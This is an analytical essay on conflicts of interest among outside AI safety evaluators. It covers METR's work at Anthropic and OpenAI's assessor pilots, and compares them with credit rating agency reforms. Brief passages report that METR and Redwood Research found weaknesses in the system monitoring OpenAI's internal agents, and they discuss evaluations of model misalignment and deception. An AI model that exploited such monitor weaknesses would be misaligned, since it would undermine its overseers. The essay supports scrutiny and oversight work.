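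No published study seems to have linked AI forecasters' holdings to their errors. A simple comparison could mislead, because people who expect fast progress have a good reason to buy AI shares, and people who work in AI tend to know more about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were far too cautious, but the experts, who probably had more money and career prospects riding on AI, were closer.

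An experiment could separate the effect of a financial stake from the effect of knowledge. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a forecasting panel a small amount of AI shares, give the other half the same value in cash, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment would make the two halves equally knowledgeable on average, so a consistent gap between their forecasts would be good evidence that the shares caused it.

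## Can a company influence an evaluator it does not pay?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records and to talk to staff. The calculation that can tempt a paid evaluator to slant a report therefore applies to an unpaid one too, except that V is the value of future access rather than future fees. If donors give a nonprofit $5 million a year because it has access to the leading AI companies, losing that access could hurt it about as much as losing a client that pays $5 million a year.

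Developers sometimes refuse to give evaluators access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

### From the September pledges to the October negotiations

Three days after that report, Amodei promised outsiders much more. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that Gyges quotes. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later,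 according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, while a bank can't remove its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes.

Both sides soon set conditions for the evaluations. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed what the companies should accept before evaluators started work there. OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes and let them request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

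In private, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Both still wanted strict control as late as October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator who has worked inside one developer could carry its methods to a rival. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

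Some of the proposed protections would also make evaluators more dependent on the companies that host them. One would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but an evaluator that lost its only host would lose all its inside access. Another would have company employees watch evaluators at work, which could discourage other staff from speaking frankly to evaluators.

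OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. But it said it reviews and approves reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

A week later, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had held the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic may therefore have described its own behaviour fairly, but the contract gave it far more power than its reply suggested. A company may never need to use a veto if evaluators avoid writing anything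 that might prompt one.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had begun its most detailed assessment of Anthropic a month before the pledges. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay for the work but gave METR free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

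Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected, although the company could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It added that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR as an organisation holds no equity in Anthropic, but any evaluator that can work only while Anthropic grants it access depends on the company operationally to some extent.

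METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

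Readers can't check how METR narrowed that range to "about twice". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

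McCandlish's agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic used the redactions to hide a dispute over the main conclusion. The redactions could still hide evidence that would lead another expert to a different figure. METR was able to share its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence the redactions removed, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

The October review had no redactions, unlike the later assessment, even though Anthropic had a stronger right to redact it. This is probably because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report for the October review, and saw much more in the later assessment. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence but also more information that the company will want to keep secret, so the published report may become harder to check as the evaluation improves.

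Midway through, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a known finding. But the division matters to anyone judging whether a company that has called for a slowdown is doing so.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. Such a review can catch a biased sentence or a mistake in the analysis, but it is less likely to reveal a question that someone hoping for an offer chose not to ask.

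The timing added another possible motive. METR published on November 5, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic therefore had to decide what METR could reveal while investors were valuing the company. There is no evidence that the share sale affected any redaction, and the main findings came out in time for investors to read them. If Anthropic had been able to hold the report for another month, investors would not have seen those findings before the sale.

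### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

Eleven days after METR's report, OpenAI announced its pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilots, but he thought none of the four had the access Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied to critics that the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under review.

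Apollo accepted less access than it had recently called necessary. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo may have judged, perhaps rightly, that limited access was a useful start. But its only alternative at OpenAI was probably no embedded access, which gave it little bargaining power.

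Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and METR accepts no payment from any AI company for its evaluations. A fee to Apollo or Goodfire would add the usual pressure to keep a client. But the limits on publication would matter even without a fee, as the terms of two of the pilots and of METR's work at Anthropic show.

| Assessment | Length | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still disclose |
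|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | Confidential information; anything that rests only on what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it | How redactions and refusals to confirm statements limit the conclusions |

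OpenAI has the final say over what each assessor examines. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The largest run is a sensible choice, because a company trying to avoid bad news would be more likely to offer a small or old one. But OpenAI expects different assessors to examine different parts of its safety case, so each could approve its own part while a problem in how the parts fit together went unnoticed.

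Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and its report will include every request OpenAI declined, which gives OpenAI a reason to be generous. OpenAI also has the right to approve the staff Transluce sends, but Transluce has not promised to publish any rejections. Such a right is an ordinary precaution, but a company could also use it to turn away a known critic, and the public might never find out.

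OpenAI's supply of computing can also affect the findings. If an embedded team has to run its tests on the developer's machines, the developer can limit how many times the team tries to make a model misbehave, and fewer attempts tend to find fewer failures. Free computing is therefore safer when the contract fixes a generous amount in advance.

Apollo's contract bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because OpenAI is unlikely to give that as its reason, and a description of a failed safeguard may be both embarrassing and confidential. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is probably the stronger protection.

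The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Transluce will test at least one such model. As Apollo has argued, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If Transluce found that the internal model was deceptive and the released ones were not, it could report only the favorable results in detail. OpenAI's board committee on safety would still receive the full findings.

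The same committee is the final level of appeal for Transluce's complaints. A dispute over access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though Transluce can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI has a general dispute-resolution protocol for the pilots. The committee can consider more than management's immediate interests, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation, so Transluce cannot appeal to an outside body.

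Computer security researchers normally tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it, so that the company has time to fix it before attackers learn of it. Such a delay also makes sense for a working jailbreak, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak. Nobody can exploit that finding, and a delay may let the company release the model before its customers hear about the problem.

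Renewal may put more pressure on Transluce than any other term. Its six-week pilot should end around mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled the terms. Transluce may therefore have to write a report on OpenAI while asking OpenAI for broader access. METR is in a similar position because OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to its second assessment, which would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged in its Anthropic assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

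### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees may know about problems that are not in any document. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR. She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read staff Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

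Under that process, Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Attestation helps keep rumours and misunderstood casual remarks out of public reports, but it relies on the company to certify statements against itself. Worried employees also have to accept that managers may learn of the conversation, and those with the most serious complaints may be the least willing to take that risk.

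An evaluator can't easily measure this effect. Employees who say less in interviews may have less to report, or they may be afraid. Former OpenAI safety researchers have also called the conditions of the pilots unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

### Unwelcome findings from unpaid evaluators

METR's reviews are the best evidence against the view that companies can silence unpaid evaluators. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

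METR was no less critical in October, when Jurkovic and colleagues judged that Anthropic's August report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

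The November findings were awkward instead because METR told readers that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had said in that report, in August, that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

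OpenAI has also received unwelcome results. In a three-week exercise inside the company, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

These reports show that an unpaid evaluator can embarrass the company that gives it access. However, in all three of these reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the evidence or the disclosure but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It gave reasons each time, and it may well have been right. But calling an argument weak harms a developer much less than calling its model dangerous, and an evaluator might be willing to do only the first. A review that finds a low risk can't show whether the evaluator would have been willing to report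 a high one.

The number of harsh reports is also weak evidence of how often evaluators hold back. Suppose ten possible assessments would each uncover a serious problem. If the developer blocks four and evaluators soften their reports on three others, the public sees three harsh reports. It would also see three if only three problems existed and evaluators reported each one in full.

The public usually doesn't learn about assessments that never begin. It knows about the dropped check of Anthropic's computing only because METR disclosed it, and about the model withheld from the British institute because a journalist reported it. Evaluators can also leave a sensitive question outside their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but does not review whether Anthropic was right to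 leave that evidence out.

A softened verdict is even harder to detect. METR published two versions of its May review and explained the differences. It did the same for its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage (METR, 2026). For the October review, it disclosed that Anthropic's feedback had led to minor changes in wording and method but had not changed any conclusion. This unusual openness would reveal whether a company pressed for a milder verdict after reading a draft, but not whether the evaluator left something out of the first draft because it guessed the company would object.

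## What did reform change at the credit rating agencies?

A reader of an AI evaluation can seldom find out whether the evaluator held something back. Credit ratings are easier to check, because they can be compared with later defaults and because two or three agencies often rate the same bond. Regulators have also changed the agencies' rules several times since 2006. Economists have therefore measured how much a financial stake shifts a rating and, in a few cases, whether a reform made any difference.

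### How issuers came to pay

Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors, which worked only if subscribers didn't share them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites another economist's observation that the agencies began charging issuers just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

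For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P, the other big agency, charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers, when the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

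The increase occurred only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. But the comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

Issuers agreed to pay for ratings partly because they increasingly needed them. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began officially recognising certain agencies and let brokers hold less capital against bonds those agencies rated highly. Other regulators wrote ratings into their rules for banks, insurers and pension funds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out that ratings could now affect demand for bonds through such rules even if the ratings conveyed no information about risk. An agency could therefore lose some of investors'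 trust and still have plenty of customers.

The fees were small compared with what issuers borrowed. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 percent of most bond issues, or at most $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

### How the ratings of structured debt failed

The conflict did the most damage in structured debt, which banks build out of other loans. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans or bonds that pays several layers of investors in order, so losses hit the bottom layer first. If the top layer makes up 70 percent of the deal, its investors lose money only after losses exceed 30 percent of the pool. The agency decides how large the top layer can be and still deserve AAA, the highest rating.

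*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA layer larger than its main model allowed. According to a 2009 draft by Griffin and Tang, banks could run the rating software for free before they asked for a rating, and then adjust the deal. If a bank couldn't agree with an agency, it could pay a small cancellation fee and try another.

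According to the draft, 84 percent of the adjustments favoured the issuer, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share of the deal. The riskiest fifth of the deals gained the most. For a typical deal in that group, the model would have allowed 42.6 percent to be AAA, but the agency allowed 69.4 percent. This reduced the share of the deal that would absorb losses before the AAA investors did from 57.4 to 30.6 percent. Differences in the managers' experience or in insurance didn't explain the adjustments, and the deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

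The agency also appears to have applied a looser default standard than the one it published. Of the AAA-rated CDOs that closed before April 2007, only 1.4 percent met its AAA standard, and most of the rest met only the standard for AA, the next category down. Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA layers would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its standard. BBB is the lowest category of "investment grade", the safer part of the scale.

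These results show that the agency departed from its rules in the issuers' favour, but not why. Rating shopping, which theoretical models predict for assets this complex, is one possible explanation. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that layers rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than layers with only one AAA rating. If shopping were the only problem, the layers with two ratings should have been safer, because the issuer had less room to hide an unfavourable opinion. The paper also found that each agency loosened its ratings when its rival's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests that the agencies were competing for the business.

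Honest mistakes also contributed to the poor ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that S&P's ratings were somewhat inflated, but it attributes much of the problem to models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting together in a bad economy. Such models would have produced poor ratings no matter who paid the agency. According to the final report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

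### What the new rules do

Congress had already passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in September 2006. It replaced the SEC's informal system of recognition with public registration, which made it easier for new agencies to enter, and let the SEC regulate conflicts of interest. It also barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' rating methods. The first rules took effect in June 2007, after most of the CDOs that would fail had been sold.

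The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office within the SEC to inspect every registered agency each year. It also required the agencies to have independent directors and federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules. Most of the American bans on conflicts of interest are in the SEC's Rule 17g-5, which the commission has expanded several times. In Europe, a 2009 regulation and its amendments of 2011 and 2013 put the agencies under a single supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

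| Source of pressure | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A very large client | No rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous year | The agency must name clients that supply more than 5% of its revenue |
| Shares in the rated company | No rating if the agency, or an analyst who helped decide it, directly owns the company's securities | A similar ban, and limits on what the agency's large shareholders may own |
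| Advice to the client | No rating of a company or product after advising on its structure, assets or liabilities | No such advice to rated companies |
| Sales | Analysts may not negotiate fees or take part in sales | Analysts may not negotiate fees, and their pay may not depend on revenue from the companies they rate |
| An analyst's next job | The agency must review the analyst's last year of work on the new employer | The agency must review the last two years, and the analyst must wait six months before taking a senior post there |
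| Long relationships | No limit | Analysts must rotate after four to seven years, and agencies must rotate for one kind of structured debt |

Reform left the issuer-pays model in place in both the United States and Europe. American agencies may accept an issuer's fee as long as they disclose the conflict and have procedures to manage it.

The 10 percent limit is hard for new agencies to meet because they may start with only a few clients, so the SEC has granted temporary exemptions.

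The rule separating sales from analysis has produced the clearest enforcement cases. In 2020 Morningstar's rating agency paid $3.5 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, after its analysts helped win business. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million over a mortgage deal from 2017. S&P had given the issuer preliminary feedback that contained a mistake, and when analysts found it, the sales staff pressed them to keep the rating in line with the feedback. S&P itself reported the matter to the SEC. The rule didn't prevent the pressure, but it gave the company a reason to look for it and a specific breach to report.

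### Fees for other services

Agencies also sell issuers risk management, software and opinions on how a planned merger would affect their rating. In 2001 the chief executive of Fitch, the third-largest agency, said the firm had considered selling such opinions and had seen the potential conflicts, but it began selling them the following year.

Researchers could study these sales in India because its regulator required agencies, from 2010, to report which rated companies also bought other services from them. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used the reports to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, of which 473 had bought other services. The three largest Indian agencies were wholly or partly owned by S&P, Moody's and Fitch or competed with their subsidiaries, so the business was much like the American one.

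Companies that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than companies that didn't. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+.) Most of that gap exists because larger and sounder companies buy more services, so Baghai and Becker compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that didn't, and the gap grew with the amount the company paid.

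Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from the agency defaulted more often over the next year. This suggests that their higher ratings did not simply reflect something good the agency had learned about them through the extra work. The evidence is some of the best in the literature because it compares different agencies' ratings of the same company and then checks the result against defaults. Its main weakness is that only 19 percent of the observations came from companies rated by more than one agency that year.

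The Indian agencies kept their consulting in separate subsidiaries, behind internal barriers, but the bias still appeared. Banning agencies from selling anything else to the companies they rate would address the problem more directly. Baghai and Becker knew of only one American restriction on non-rating services, a much narrower ban on agencies rating their own advice. They doubted that it changed much, because forbidden advice is hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback during a rating.

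The size of the rating fee may matter less. Baghai and Becker mention an earlier study that found no clear link between the fee and the rating in a small sample of American bonds, though its margins of error were wide.

### Owners with other investments

Moody's became a separate public company in October 2000. Over the next decade, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 percent of it. Both also owned shares in many companies that Moody's rated.

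Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's gave more generous ratings than its rivals to companies in which two of its large shareholders had important investments. In their 2015 draft, which covers 9,550 new bonds issued between 2001 and 2010, Moody's rated those companies' bonds 0.467 notches higher than S&P did, after allowing for differences between the companies and bonds. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's made it 71 days later.

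Superior information is an unlikely explanation for this favourable treatment, because the companies hadn't received it before Moody's was listed and their higher ratings didn't correspond to lower expected default rates. The evidence is also consistent with nobody at Berkshire having asked for a favour, since large investors publish their holdings and the companies themselves had reason to mention them.

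Going public may have had wider effects on Moody's. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia and colleagues (2014) found that Moody's ratings of corporate bonds and structured debt became more favourable than S&P's after the listing, especially for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest.

American rules restrict what the agency and its analysts own, but the European rules of 2013 also restrict the agency's owners. An agency may not rate a company if someone who owns at least 10 percent of the agency also owns at least 10 percent of that company. The agency must disclose the overlap when both stakes are at least 5 percent. An investor who owns 5 percent of one agency generally may not own 5 percent of another.

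These thresholds would miss much of what Kedia and colleagues found. Davis owned an average of 6.9 percent of Moody's, so the ban would not have applied to its investments. Berkshire owned an average of 16.4 percent, but the ban would have covered only companies in which it also held a tenth of the shares. Kedia and colleagues counted an investment as important if it made up at least 0.25 percent of the investor's portfolio, and a holding that is very large for Berkshire can be a small share of a big company's stock. A limit based on the investment's value to the owner would fit the evidence better.

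ESMA has still enforced the rules, fining Fitch €5.1 million in 2019 and Moody's €3.7 million in 2021 for breaches that involved their shareholders' interests in rated companies. These cases show that the rules cover some real conflicts, but nobody seems to have tested whether ratings changed as a result.

### Analysts who leave for the companies they rated

Dodd-Frank required agencies to disclose which analysts left to work for firms they had covered, as ProMarket explains. Researchers could then examine the ratings those analysts had given before they left. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared them with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other companies they covered.

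Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable view of job changes. She followed 245 Moody's analysts who worked on 24,406 structured-debt ratings between 2000 and 2009, and measured their accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected their ratings. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts couldn't protect their own records. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank, a 78 percent increase.

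Banks might simply have hired analysts who were already good. To separate talent from effort, Kempf looked at how the same analyst's accuracy changed when a bank job became more likely, for instance because banks were hiring more. A one-standard-deviation rise in that likelihood improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent. But Kempf also found that a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its deals.

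The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found favouritism toward a specific future employer, and Kempf also found that the general prospect of a better job made analysts work harder. She argues for narrow limits on moves to companies that an analyst has recently rated, because a broad ban would remove much of the incentive to do good work. The look-back review fits this advice quite well because it concentrates on the analyst's future employer, which both studies found analysts favoured, and leaves analysts free to move.

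The weakness of this review is that the agency conducts it itself. An agency that finds bias has to correct a rating that a client paid for, and that client now employs someone who knows how the agency works. No study seems to have examined how often these reviews have changed a rating, or whether the prospect of one has made departing analysts more careful.

Promotions within the agency may matter as much as outside offers, and rules about departures don't address them. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, 2016) found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies.

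### More competitors, and a different kind of competitor

Legislators hoped that the 2006 Act would improve ratings by letting in more competitors. Becker and Milbourn tested that idea by studying the rise of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved across industries from 1995 to 2006.

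The two older agencies' ratings went up where Fitch gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch rise for about one company in five, or one in nine after allowing for permanent differences between companies. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch provided little competition, but only 2.2 times as likely when it provided a lot.

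Rating shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the result and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. A third agency with the same source of income probably did not improve ratings, and may have made them worse.

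A rival paid by investors had a better effect. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, a small investor-paid agency, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and if it picked them when their finances were changing fast, S&P might have become more responsive anyway.

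Investor-paid ratings have conflicts of interest too. An investor who already owns a bond may want a high rating, and one who is betting against it will want a low one. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its registration, including a claim that it didn't know its subscribers' positions. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Egan-Jones staff knew some clients' holdings, and sometimes whether those clients would gain or lose if a bond's price fell.

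Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings were not uniformly better than issuer-paid ones. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often. The benefit that Xia measured may therefore have come from having a second opinion from an agency with a different source of income, rather than from that opinion being better.

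The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the crisis, higher-rated structured debt defaulted less often than lower-rated structured debt. That shows the agencies could rank the deals, but it's a weak defence against the charge that they inflated ratings, because an agency that raised every rating by three notches would still have ranked the deals correctly.

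One part of Rule 17g-5 is meant to produce second opinions without a second fee. Since June 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured deal has had to post the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can use it to issue unsolicited ratings. An agency that looks at ten or more deals this way in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, which discourages it from using the information only to study its rivals.

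The idea addresses both shopping and catering, since a rival with the same data could publicly contradict an inflated rating. But agencies have issued very few unrequested ratings this way, though some have published comments on other agencies' deals. The rule gave them the information but no income to pay for the work, and little reason to offend banks that might hire them for the next deal.

### The plan to assign raters

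In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers of structured debt from choosing the agency that would rate each deal first. A new board, made up mostly of investors, would have assigned that agency. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought additional ratings, but an agency could no longer have won the first assignment by promising a good grade. The board would have judged the agencies' performance and could have given more work to the accurate ones.

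The House and Senate negotiators who settled the final text of Dodd-Frank replaced Franken's proposal with section 939F. It required the SEC to study the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. This left the commission free to do nothing after the study. If it did set up a system, it had to adopt Franken's version unless it found a better alternative.

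The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The commission has proposed no assignment system since. The staff raised practical objections that nobody could settle without trying the plan, but they did not show that it would fail. Investors might take an assigned rating for an official endorsement. Agencies with a guaranteed flow of work might have less reason to do it well. And the board would have to judge the accuracy of ratings on products that might not default for many years.

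A small trial could have tested several of these objections. The board could have assigned raters to a random half of the deals of one type and then compared the ratings with later losses. By 2013, however, few banks were issuing the kind of mortgage debt that had caused the crisis, so a trial would have been slow. The political pressure for one had also faded by then.

Europe tried rotation instead, on a very small scale. The European Commission first proposed that most issuers change agencies every few years, but the rule adopted in 2013 covers only re-securitisations, which are structured products made from other structured products. An agency may rate new re-securitisations from the same originator for up to four years. It must then wait as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, before rating them again. Small agencies are exempt, and the rule does not apply to a deal if at least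 four agencies each have more than a tenth of the re-securitisation market. Hardly anyone has issued re-securitisations since the crisis, so there is almost no evidence of the rule's effects. Europe also requires issuers of structured debt to hire two agencies, which limits their ability to shop for a single favourable rating, but they still choose both agencies.

### Ratings after the reforms

Dodd-Frank also tried to make careless ratings more expensive for the agencies. It made it easier for investors to sue them and removed an exemption that had protected them from liability when issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Because SEC rules required some asset-backed issuers to include ratings, new deals stalled at once. The SEC suspended the requirement in July 2010 and later extended the suspension indefinitely,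 so the removal of the exemption had little practical effect.

The remaining threat seems to have changed the agencies' behaviour, though not as Congress intended. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law. After the law passed, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Their downgrades also moved bond and share prices less, which suggests investors learned less from them. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

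An agency that fears lawsuits over high ratings can protect itself by lowering ratings across the board, even when it has learned nothing new. So harsher reports would not by themselves show that a reform of AI evaluation had worked. The study is limited, though, because all the major agencies came under the law together, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and because the economy was recovering from a deep recession. The researchers tried to allow for this. Another limit is that they studied corporate bonds, whose ratings had already been much better than those of structured debt.

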